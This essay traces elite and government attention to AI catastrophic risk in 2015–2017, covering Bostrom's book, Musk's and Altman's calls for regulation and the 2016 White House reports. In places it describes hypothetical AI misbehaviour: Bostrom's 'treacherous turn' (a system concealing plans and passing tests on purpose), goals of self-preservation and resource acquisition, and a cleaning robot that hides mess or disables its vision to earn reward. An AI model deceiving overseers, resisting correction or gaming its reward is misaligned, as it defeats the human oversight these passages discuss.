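# Elite attention to AI risk in 2015–2017, and what it shows about the policy turn of 2023

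## What happened between 2014 and 2017, and why it is compared with 2023

Between 2014 and 2017, prominent people began to discuss whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it might in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced the same concern, leading AI researchers signed joint declarations, and the Obama White House published reports on AI. The organisations most worried about the danger still focused mostly on research. In 2023 many of them turned to policy, putting staff, money and public effort into changing laws and government action.

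That change may have happened because the organisations came to expect advanced AI sooner than before, or because governments and the public became willing to listen. Both seem to have happened at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects by looking only at the events of 2023. The years after Bostrom's book may help separate them, because influential people were already paying attention while the organisations apparently had less reason to hurry.

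### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom did not predict when human-level AI would arrive. He thought it might come within years, later this century or not for centuries. Once it came, he argued, a superintelligence would probably follow soon after, greatly outperforming people in virtually every field. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) set out the rest of the argument as separate premises. Such a system could take control of any resource on earth, including people. Its level of ability would do very little to determine its goals (the "orthogonality thesis"). Whatever its final goal, it would probably also pursue intermediate goals that serve almost any end, such as staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged and acquiring resources (the "instrumental convergence thesis"). Together these premises make human extinction a plausible default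 outcome, which the system's makers would have to work to avoid. Bostrom added that a system too weak to overcome resistance might conceal its plans until it was strong enough. If he is right about this "treacherous turn", good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a short survey of the subject by an American charity evaluator, retells one of Bostrom's illustrations. A factory's owners give an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. The disaster happens because the owners chose a bad goal, not because the AI misunderstood it.

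GiveWell considered the argument unsettled. The argument applies only to systems that act as agents, choosing actions by their expected consequences across a very wide range of situations, and narrower tools might change the world and the risks long before any such agent exists. The speed of the last step was also in doubt, since chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. GiveWell still concluded that such large stakes and so much uncertainty favoured preparing.

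The argument includes no date for when dangerous AI will arrive, and this omission matters most for the comparison with 2023. A reader who accepts every premise can still think there is plenty of time, and may then find it strange to prioritize passing a law next year.

### The safety organisations and their vocabulary

Four organisations recur in this history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, used mathematics and formal logic to work on the problem. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others set up in 2014, ran conferences and gave research grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, funded much of the field. "Safety organisations" here means these four, any other group whose main concern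 is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and the funders of such groups.

MIRI and FHI were small institutes in 2015. GiveWell put their yearly budgets at about $1 million each, so the $10 million that Musk gave FLI that year for research grants would have covered both budgets for about five years. GiveWell's list of what a philanthropist might fund covered technical research, research on the law, ethics, economics and policy of AI, and education connected with that research, but not campaigning for a particular law.

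That omission helps define a "policy turn", which is a shift of an organisation's staff, money and public effort toward changing laws or government action, for example by drafting a bill and taking it to legislators. The definition excludes a grant to a scholar who studies how governments might regulate AI, which is closer to "field-building", spending meant to increase the number and standing of people who work on a problem. The distinction is not always clear, since a policy scholar may later become a government adviser, but without it almost any activity in 2015 would count as policy work.

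A "timeline" is a belief about when a given level of advanced AI will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution rather than a single year, because two people who agree on the middle of the range can disagree badly about the chance of arrival within a decade, which bears on whether to hurry. Timelines also depend on the level of AI in question. "Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's term, from 2016, for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Surveys of researchers instead use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but its definition varies, so dates from different surveys may not refer to the same thing. In the survey that Bostrom ran with Vincent Müller, it meant machines that can do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. The research group AI Impacts used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines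 must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### From the book to the end of 2017

The main events run as follows.

- July 2014: Oxford University Press publishes *Superintelligence* in Britain; the American edition follows in September.
- August 2014: Musk recommends the book on Twitter and warns that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.
- January 2015: FLI holds a conference in Puerto Rico and publishes an open letter on research priorities; Musk announces his $10 million gift.
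- December 2015: Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program by Google's laboratory DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- May 2016: Open Philanthropy announces that risks from advanced AI will be one of its priorities.
- October 2016: the Obama White House publishes a report on the future of AI and a federal research plan.
- January 2017: FLI gathers researchers at Asilomar in California, where they agree on 23 principles for AI.
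- July 2017: Musk tells a meeting of American state governors that they should regulate AI before it is too late.
- October 2017: Yudkowsky publishes an essay arguing that no "fire alarm" will sound before human-level AI arrives.

This report uses "the 2015–2017 window" to mean the period of elite attention from the aftermath of the book to the end of 2017, without assuming that governments were ready to act.

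The policy turn of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) recalls in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that groups concerned with the most advanced systems saw a chance to make lasting political gains and worked hard to use it. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and Britain hosted an international safety summit.

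### Kingdon's three streams

Leicht describes that moment as the opening of a "policy window", a term from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments act on some subjects and neglect most others. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy and found that they did not follow the textbook sequence, in which officials notice a problem, order a range of solutions and pick the best. He instead adapted the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, which describes organisations as places where problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice move about more or less independently. For government, he reduced these four elements to three streams.

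The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials come to regard as needing action. Officials could attend to many problems, but they can attend seriously to only a few. A disaster can draw attention to a subject overnight, but Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that it may not hold attention unless it confirms a worry that people already had. They add that sustained attention may come only when officials know that a solution already exists.

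Proposals, which Kingdon called the policy stream, develop separately and often take years. Researchers, congressional staff, budget analysts and interest groups circulate papers, give testimony and draft bills. Kingdon compared the process to natural selection in a "policy primeval soup", where ideas combine, fade and come back altered. The ideas that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and have some chance of winning elected officials' support. An advocate who starts writing a proposal when the subject reaches the front pages will probably finish too late.

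The politics stream includes the national mood, elections, the balance of power in Congress and pressure from organised interests. It determines whether officials have both the motive and the means to adopt a proposal.

A policy window is a short time in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. In their review of current research on the theory, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call it an often fleeting opportunity to join these three streams. Someone has to join them, usually a well-placed and persistent advocate, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur. Cairney and Zahariadis judge that most windows close before anyone exploits them.

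British privatisation is an example of how the streams interact. Cairney and Zahariadis summarise Zahariadis's comparison of Britain, France and Germany, in which the British problem was a new government's unwillingness to invest in state-owned industries. Telephones and railways therefore had the same problem and, since the Conservatives stayed in office for eighteen years, much the same politics. But the proposals for selling the telephone network raised fewer technical difficulties, which explains at least part of why the government floated British Telecom in 1984 and did not break up and sell British Rail until the mid-1990s.

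People sometimes confuse a policy window, which concerns what a government might do, with the "Overton window", the range of positions that someone can voice in public debate without being dismissed. A position can stay respectable for years without any legislature taking it up. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky was pessimistic even about respectability. He doubted that any event would make it common knowledge that acting on AI risk was both due and socially acceptable.

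Cairney and Zahariadis worry that Kingdon's theory is a flexible metaphor whose parts are hard to define and measure. If a government does nothing, an analyst can always say afterwards that one of the streams must have been missing. Applied to AI, that reasoning would be circular, because the lack of policy work in 2015 would be used as evidence for the missing opening that is supposed to explain it. Each stream therefore needs evidence that is independent of the outcome.

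### What each explanation predicts

The "timeline explanation" is the claim that safety organisations turned to policy in 2023 because they came to expect advanced AI sooner. An organisation that expects to have decades can train researchers first, let them work out what a sensible rule would be, and lobby once the technology is concrete enough to regulate. If it comes to expect advanced AI within several years, it no longer has time to work in that order, and government action becomes one of the few measures that might take effect soon enough. On this explanation, attention from famous people in 2015 would have changed little, because nobody who expected to have decades needed to use it right away.

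The "opportunity explanation" is that AI risk advocates turned to policy in 2023 because governments and the public became willing to listen. On this view, lobbying officials who refuse to meet is wasted effort, so a sensible organisation works on other things until they are willing. Kingdon's framework lends this some support. Cairney and Zahariadis note that when major legislation looks likely, many participants arrive to attach proposals to it. But Kingdon also observed that the successful advocates had been waiting in and around government with their proposals ready, so they had started work before the opportunity came.

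If opportunity alone is enough to produce a policy turn, the elite attention of 2015–2017 should have produced one, provided it was a real opening. If short timelines are necessary, even a real opening should not have done so. A real opening with no policy turn would therefore count against the claim that opportunity is enough. It would fit the timeline explanation without proving it, because the organisations of 2015 lacked other things besides urgency, including money and ready proposals.

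The two explanations also overlap in practice. Leicht suspects that the push after 2022 came too early, because it created organised opponents before the worst dangers were visible. But he grants that groups who believed this was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. How many more openings an organisation expects depends on its timeline, so organisations with different timelines can value the same opening very differently.

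The comparison then depends on two premises that need testing. The first is that a real opening existed in 2015–2017. Musk's warnings and the researchers' signatures are evidence about the problem stream, but they are little help in judging whether officials wanted to act or had any proposals to adopt. There is some reason to doubt that they had proposals, since when FLI invited bids in 2015 for research centres on AI policy, one of its suggested questions was which policies were worth studying at all. The second premise is that no broad policy turn followed. Testing it requires evidence of where staff, money and public effort went, which the organisations' publications alone can't provide. The comparison also assumes that in 2015–2017 the organisations expected advanced AI to arrive later than they did in 2023, and this can be checked against recorded forecasts.

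## What Elon Musk and other public figures asked governments to do

Musk was asking for AI regulation by October 2014 at the latest, though people remember his warnings better than his requests. The requests are more useful than the warnings for judging whether a law was possible, because an official can agree with a warning and still have nothing to propose.

### The first requests, in 2014 and 2015

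On 24 October 2014, while answering audience questions at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said he was "increasingly inclined" to think that there should be some regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps national and international, to prevent something very foolish. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on extinction risks, quoted the remark in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he also guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared its developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who summons a demon, sure that he can control it. He didn't say which body should oversee AI, what powers it should have or when dangerous AI might arrive.

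The physicist Stephen Hawking had published an essay on AI that spring, which had already started arguments about whether robots would enslave people, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*. In 2017, NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* listed Hawking and Bill Gates beside Musk as prominent people who had warned about AI. It mentioned no policy that Hawking or Gates supported and no date they expected for advanced AI, so it shows little more than that they were paying attention to the issue.

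Sam Altman asked for much more. He wanted the American government, and every other government, to regulate the development of what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In early 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, he wrote two blog posts on the subject. The first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, described it as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's book. He wrote that it was hard to have strong opinions about whether such a system was ten or a hundred years away. In the second, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) places in the first week of March, he called for regulation even though he leaned towards "probably still decades away".

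Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, proposed a new agency, because he thought the government had lost the technology industry's trust. It would have several tasks:

- Look anywhere in the world for groups that seemed to be training such a system or getting help from one, and have companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing their methods.
- Require safeguards beyond a certain point in development. Companies might have to work on computers cut off from any network, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
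- Require the first superhuman system to follow built-in rules: do no harm to humanity, detect rival systems, and otherwise leave the world alone.
- Fund groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.
- Work out a longer-term plan for living alongside such systems, which Altman thought could wait.

Altman expected critics to call the list too vague, and agreed with them. He also doubted the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to build in the rules for the first system. Of his measures, the reporting requirement looks closest to passing Kingdon's test of technical workability, since a company could have shown its systems to an official in 2015, while most of the others depended on research no one had done.

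Altman also gave three reasons why people had discussed the danger so much and the remedies so little: many did not believe that machines could ever match human thought, working out what to do was very hard, and superhuman AI was probably decades away while other problems were pressing. The third reason is close to the timeline explanation for the policy turn of 2023, and Altman gave it eight years earlier. But he called for a regulator even though he shared the long timeline. A long timeline could still deter an organisation from hiring lobbyists, which costs much more than writing a blog post.

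The safety organisations knew about the proposal. Altman thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for reading drafts of both posts. He especially thanked the AI researcher Dario Amodei. Those who read the drafts may not have agreed with them, but if these organisations stayed out of lobbying in 2015, unfamiliarity with the idea of an AI regulator was not the reason.

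### The meeting with Obama and the postponed letter

Musk also says that he took his request to President Obama. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, excerpted in Time, the two met one-on-one in May 2015, and Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but Musk realised that the issue would not become a high enough priority for Obama to act. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes Musk's account of the result at greater length.

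If that is accurate, it counts against a real opening in 2015, because a president who understood the danger but ranked it below everything else would have been unlikely to respond to lobbying. But Musk is the only source for the account. He repeated it on Twitter in April 2023, saying that he had used his only private meeting with Obama to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX (Fortune, 2023). In *Complaint* (2024), which opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk again said that he had advocated regulation. Testifying in 2026, he said that he "really just wanted to warn" Obama. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, then asked whether anyone except Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk has been consistent about the subject of the meeting, but less so about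 whether he asked Obama for anything. His view that Obama would not act is also a guess about Obama's priorities.

Musk's correspondence from the same weeks is better evidence, because it was not written for the public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails released through his litigation with OpenAI and in the company's blog posts. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. Since it would happen anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google do it first, and he suggested starting a laboratory. He said the laboratory would comply with and aggressively support all regulation.

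A month later Altman sent a fuller plan, which mentioned a "regulation letter". He wanted to release the letter once the laboratory was under way, presenting it as his further thoughts on what constraints the world needed. Musk would not have to sign it. Altman suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied "Agree on all" the same day.

The delay may have been tactical, since a letter from the head of a working AI laboratory might carry more weight than one from an investor. But if Altman and Musk had believed that Congress or the White House was ready to act and might soon lose interest, they would have had a strong reason to send the letter at once, and they put the laboratory first. Musk's known spending in 2015 also went to research, through his gift to FLI in January and his support for OpenAI from December.

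In February 2016, Musk emailed his OpenAI colleagues that the chance of DeepMind creating what he called a "deep mind" within two to three years was probably above 10%, though perhaps not above 50%. He did not define the term, and he was urging them to recruit faster, so he may have exaggerated. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. But if Musk meant what he wrote, he saw a serious chance of something like general AI before 2020, which was a very short timeline for 2016. If short timelines explain why people turn to government, Musk should have done so. He did ask for regulation, but most of the effort visible in these emails went into building a competitor to DeepMind, which suggests that urgency alone does not determine how someone responds.

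### The governors' meeting of July 2017

Musk made his best-known request on 15 July 2017, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. More than thirty state governors attended the session. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada interviewed him for about an hour, and AI took up only a small part of it (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk'*).

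The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, a transcript of the session, shows that Musk began with the dangers of bad regulation. He told the governors that rules last forever unless someone gets rid of them, and he recalled old state laws that required a person with a lantern to walk ahead of every car. AI came up when Sandoval passed on a question about whether robots would take everyone's jobs.

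Musk answered that robots would do everything better than people, but that AI also posed a greater danger. Car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harm some members of society, he said, but AI threatened civilisation as a whole. He later gave an example, which he stressed was hypothetical, of an AI told to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It could buy defence stocks, sell consumer stocks and start a war, for instance by hacking an airline's computers to send a passenger plane over a combat zone and then tipping off the forces below that an enemy aircraft was overhead. As in Bostrom's paperclip factory example, the AI does great harm in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

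Musk gave two reasons for regulating AI. Governments normally set up a regulator after a series of disasters, a public outcry and years of resistance from industry, and he thought that by then it would be too late for AI. He also argued that a company that slowed down on its own would lose to its rivals, and its shareholders would ask why it had slowed down. In his view, only a regulator could make every company pause until the regulator was convinced that going ahead was safe.

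Musk became more specific when the governors pressed him. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, asked what he would advise a group of leaders to do. Musk said they should first learn as much as possible and look closely at how fast the technology was moving. Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. He suggested that a hasty government might have banned natural gas because it was colourless, odourless and explosive. He asked Musk what kind of regulation he had in mind, beyond telling companies to slow down.

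Musk asked for "a standard regulatory agency" that would first learn what AI developers were doing and then write rules to protect the public. He expected most AI companies to complain that regulation would force them to move to China, but he did not believe it, since Boeing had not moved there to escape aviation rules.

Musk proposed a regulatory agency, a first step and, in his earlier answer, an eventual power to halt development. He did not say which systems the agency would cover, what companies would have to disclose, what would justify a pause or which level of government should create the agency. The American regulators he held up as models, such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, are federal, and no governor can create a federal agency. Altman's blog post two years earlier had been more detailed.

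Musk also didn't say when he expected the AI he feared to arrive. He predicted that almost all new cars would drive themselves within ten years, but about this AI he said only that regulation should come "pronto". Without a date, even a governor who believed everything he said could have put off regulation until the next legislative session.

He also had a request that the governors could grant. The news agency AP reported that he asked some of them to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, and that he met some governors privately.

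### How governors, executives and researchers replied

Seven governors questioned Musk from the floor. Two asked about AI, and the others asked about solar panels, the hacking of cars, petrol prices, Tesla's share price and NASA. That was little interest in what Musk had just called the greatest risk facing civilisation, but Hickenlooper took it seriously. He told NPR three days later that you could have heard a pin drop, and that he had thought about AI more than anything else he heard that weekend.

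NPR reported that Hickenlooper was looking into how states could respond. He suggested that a bipartisan group of governors work through possible solutions, as some were then doing with health care. He described the danger as a weapon that could cut off a city's electricity or water. This is closer to a cyberattack than to the danger Bostrom described, which doesn't require anyone to intend harm. A threat like a cyberattack might have been easier to legislate about, since officials already worried about cybersecurity.

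The most definite official response in the press coverage of those weeks was Hickenlooper's plan to look into the matter. Nearly three weeks after the session, Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, could only speculate that the governors might already be acting. By the end of 2017, Congress had not created the kind of agency Musk described.

Ducey's objection is serious, and Musk answered only half of it. An agency that begins by gathering information is a reasonable reply to the point that nobody yet knows what to regulate. It does not address Ducey's other point, that policymakers don't usually get in front of entrepreneurs. That was a view about the proper role of government, which more information about AI would not necessarily have changed.

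Musk's best-known critic in the industry was Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. In April 2016, a *New York Times* journalist asked Musk's office to respond to Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that an AI catastrophe was much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. Musk replied, in the OpenAI emails, that every powerful technology can do both good and harm and that no single company or person should control AI. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote. He did not mention a regulator. Zuckerberg criticised him again after the governors' meeting, and Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

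Musk then asked for less on a Tesla earnings call in early August 2017, in remarks that Korosec quotes in full. He distinguished insight from oversight, saying that the government should at least understand what was going on and then decide which rules were appropriate. He denied that he wanted to stop the development of AI. Less than three weeks earlier, he had told the governors that regulators should make companies pause. The two statements are compatible if the pause comes later, but the August statement proposed little that anyone would oppose or that a government could enact.

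AI researchers and developers mostly doubted the premise. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, told NPR that people who predict a robot takeover are projecting human traits onto machines. He said the desire to dominate is linked to testosterone, not intelligence. This is a fair answer to films about killer robots, but not to Bostrom's argument, which requires only a machine that finds resources useful for some other goal. Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* that other supporters of AI called the concern premature because the technology was still so limited. Musk had offered no date of his own, so he had given the governors little with which to answer this claim about timelines.

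Some critics also doubted Musk's motives. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* cites a *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd in which they argued that he cared less about saving the world than about polishing his brand.

All of this shows that AI risk was salient: prominent people noticed it and thought it worth arguing about. Musk told a room full of governors that AI threatened civilisation, and they gave him a respectful hearing. That puts the warning inside the Overton window for at least some officials, even if Zuckerberg would have kept it out. But salience is only part of Kingdon's problem stream. The public statements add only one governor's curiosity to his politics stream and an outline of an agency to his policy stream.

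### Musk's explanation of why he failed

Musk has explained the lack of action in several ways. In 2017 he told the governors that the danger seemed too "ethereal", and that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. Speaking to Isaacson about Obama, he attributed the inaction to the president's priorities. In his 2024 complaint, he alleged that he had called for measures ranging from voluntary moratoria to regulation and that his calls "largely fell on deaf ears".

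The last version helped Musk's case. He was accusing OpenAI of betraying a mission to develop AI for humanity's benefit, and a long record of ignored warnings made him a more sympathetic plaintiff. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed out to his lawyers that, despite the risks of AI, he was building a company in exactly the same field. Savitt suggested in cross-examination that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. The judge later accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about OpenAI's turn to making money, so the dismissal does little to settle what he said to Obama in 2015.

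News reports from the time support part of Musk's account. He called for oversight in October 2014 and for an agency in July 2017, years before his lawsuit gave him a reason to say he had. His claim that these calls fell on "deaf ears" is harder to accept. It leaves out that in June 2015 he agreed to postpone a letter on regulation, a month after a meeting at which, by his own account, the president had understood the problem. It also leaves out Hickenlooper, who listened and said that he wanted to work on it.

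A less flattering explanation also fits these events. Musk seldom asked for regulation, often did so only in answer to someone else's question, and spoke in general terms without giving officials a bill to introduce. Nobody appears to have built support in advance for the agency he wanted, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs did for their proposals, so we cannot tell from the lack of an agency whether officials would have refused a serious proposal.

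## The 2016 White House reports and other government documents

Musk never gave officials a bill to consider, but in 2016 the White House sought advice on AI. Over about seven months, its staff held public workshops, invited anyone to send written comments, and published three reports. The reports are better evidence of what officials thought than Musk's later recollections, because in them officials wrote down both a forecast for advanced AI and the policy they thought followed from it.

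### The workshops and the request for information

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer, announced a series of workshops on AI. Felten worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. He wrote that AI carried some risk and raised policy challenges "from jobs and the economy to safety and regulatory questions", as FedScoop quoted him. Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* reported that the plan included four workshops, an interagency working group and a public report later in the year. Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, joked that a series of White House workshops was the surest sign that a topic had arrived.

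It is hard to tell how much Bostrom and Musk had to do with this. A comment under *White House announces a series of workshops on AI* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, listed Bostrom's book and FLI's open letter among the signs of growing awareness, but the commenter was an outsider and was guessing. Officials mentioned "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" in their October report, so they had at least heard the warnings.

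OSTP later added a fifth workshop and ran all five between 24 May and 7 July. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The workshop in Pittsburgh on 28 June was about safety and control. Dario Amodei spoke there about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper on which he was first author. Its running example is a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess might cover the mess up or disable its own vision, and one that learns by trial and error might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, also argued at the workshop that AI algorithms were too opaque for anyone to predict their failures by inspecting them. He thought the best available precaution was to make a long list of bad outcomes and test for each.

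OSTP published its request for information on 27 June and closed it on 22 July. Felten and Lyons (2016) counted 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profits and companies, and released all of them in September.

### What the three reports recommended

The first two reports came out on 12 October 2016. The main one was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies and had set up a subcommittee on AI that May, with Felten as a co-chair.

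Most of the council's 23 recommendations concerned AI that already existed. It advised agencies to release more data for training AI systems, recruit senior technical experts and check that software used in decisions about individuals was accurate and fair. It also advised the Department of Transportation to keep adapting its rules for drones and self-driving cars, and universities to teach ethics to students of AI.

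Five of the recommendations concern more advanced systems. The subcommittee should monitor progress in AI and report to senior officials, especially about milestones. The government should watch for the same milestones in other countries, and industry should tell the government if it expects to reach one soon. The government should prioritise basic and long-term AI research. AI researchers and safety professionals should work together towards a mature field of AI safety engineering.

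The council published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* on the same day. The plan set out seven strategies for federally funded research, including one to make AI systems safe and secure. That strategy included a short passage on long-term safety, which called for research on systems that might one day rewrite their own software and on ways for machines to learn human values. MIRI and FHI had worked on long-term safety for years, and it now had a small place in a federal plan. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but the plan left agencies to set their own research programmes.

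Officials also worried about having too little AI. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]", because the economy needed faster productivity growth.

The Executive Office of the President published the third report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December. It said that "aggressive policy action" would be needed to help Americans whom automation left worse off. Feldman (2017), in *White House Frames AI Policy*, summarised its three main recommendations, which were that the government should invest in AI, train people for future jobs and strengthen support for workers who lose their jobs. The training proposal meant increasing funding sixfold to match what Germany spends. The most forceful language in the three reports was about jobs,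 and none of these proposals was about losing control of AI.

None of the recommendations were binding. The council could advise agencies but could not pass laws, and it had no authority over the companies and universities it advised. Much of the December programme needed money from Congress. Obama issued no executive order on AI before he left office.

The same government did impose binding rules where the danger was concrete and an agency already had the power to act. In August 2016, a Federal Aviation Administration rule took effect for commercial drones weighing under 55 pounds. It required operators to have a licence, keep the drone in sight and below 400 feet, and fly only by day. The Department of Defense had required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons since 2012. A general unwillingness to regulate AI products therefore does not explain the lack of rules for general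 AI. The Federal Aviation Administration had supervised aircraft for decades, but no such agency existed for AI research.

### The forecast for general AI

The council defined general AI as a future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It thought that a "broad chasm" separated this from existing AI, and that decades of attempts to cross it had made little headway. In the cover letter, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith wrote that broadly applicable, human-level intelligence was "very unlikely" in the next 20 years. According to the main text, private-sector experts also thought that general AI was at least decades away, and the council's technology committee agreed.

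The evidence in the report is less one-sided than the cover letter. One footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. The council also cites the survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Someone who gives even odds for 2040 would not normally call arrival by 2036 very unlikely. Another footnote cites a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The council used such findings to warn against excessive optimism about AI, citing Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, which was off by thirty years. But the same findings are also a reason to doubt a confident forecast that human-level AI will not arrive within 20 years.

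The council described, without ridicule, the scenario in which machines improve themselves until people can no longer understand or control them, with extinction as the worst outcome. It then gave the technology committee's assessment that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The committee reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

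### When the same policies are right either way

This argument is appealing because it would let a government act sensibly without deciding whether Bostrom was right, since the same policy would be best either way.

Some measures can help with both current and longer-term risks. An agency that hires people who understand machine learning will be better prepared for both biased sentencing software and superintelligence. Similarly, a cleaning robot that hides a mess to earn its reward is a nuisance today, but a far more capable system that cheats in the same way could be a disaster, and research on the first problem might help with the second.

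Whether it works for everything depends on how long the government has and how long its preparations take. Suppose that a licensing body for AI developers would need ten years to go from the first draft of a law to a full staff of inspectors. If dangerous AI is certain to be fifty years away, the government can safely put off the decision for forty years, and the right policy for now is the same either way. If there is instead a 10% chance that it is only fifteen years away, the government can safely wait only five. It then has to decide whether a 10% chance of being unprepared justifies starting early, a question the committee had set aside. The answer depends on how bad the outcome would be.

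A late start would matter less if officials could count on a clear warning, which is presumably why the council emphasized milestones so heavily. But the warning has to come early enough for the government to build whatever it needs, and someone has to have the authority to act on it. One milestone that researchers at the workshops suggested was transfer learning, in which a system that has learnt to translate English into Spanish can quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. ChatGPT, released six years later and well within the 20 years, could do all of these things. This is the kind of sign the researchers had in mind, though it doesn't make ChatGPT general AI.

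The two cases also call for different policies on monitoring. The council asked companies to keep the government informed voluntarily, but acknowledged that commercial laboratories might become more secretive as they competed, which would make progress harder to follow. Voluntary reports are probably enough if the fears are unjustified. If they are justified, the government most needs to hear from the laboratories with the most reason to withhold information, and it needs the legal power to make them report. Altman had proposed such a power the year before.

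Research funding raises the same difficulty. More money for all kinds of AI research was an obvious improvement if Furman was right that the country's problem was too little AI. But if Bostrom was right, money that makes AI more capable without making it safer could shorten the time left to prepare, so it matters a great deal how the money is divided between capability and safety. Testing may also be less useful against advanced systems than Moore's advice suggests. It can catch the errors of a photo-captioning program, but a system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would pass the tests on purpose.

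The committee wrote "almost exactly" and limited its claim to the near and medium term, so a few exceptions don't refute it. The argument was reasonable for a government that was sure it had several decades. But the claim about policy depends on that forecast, so it gives a government that doubts the forecast no reason to wait.

In 2016, officials cited their long timeline for advanced AI as a reason not to let the danger shape policy, which makes it harder to separate the two explanations of 2023. If officials later expected advanced AI sooner, that alone could have created an opportunity, even for organisations whose own timelines had not changed.

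### Obama's interview

Obama made a similar argument in the November 2016 issue of *Wired*, which he guest-edited. He chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI. According to MIT News, the magazine published the conversation online on 12 October, the day the two reports came out.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes Obama on general AI. He thought it was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He still saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming "over the course of three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", he said, their children or grandchildren could work out what to do. He added "if ever" because some people thought the problem was much harder than it looked.

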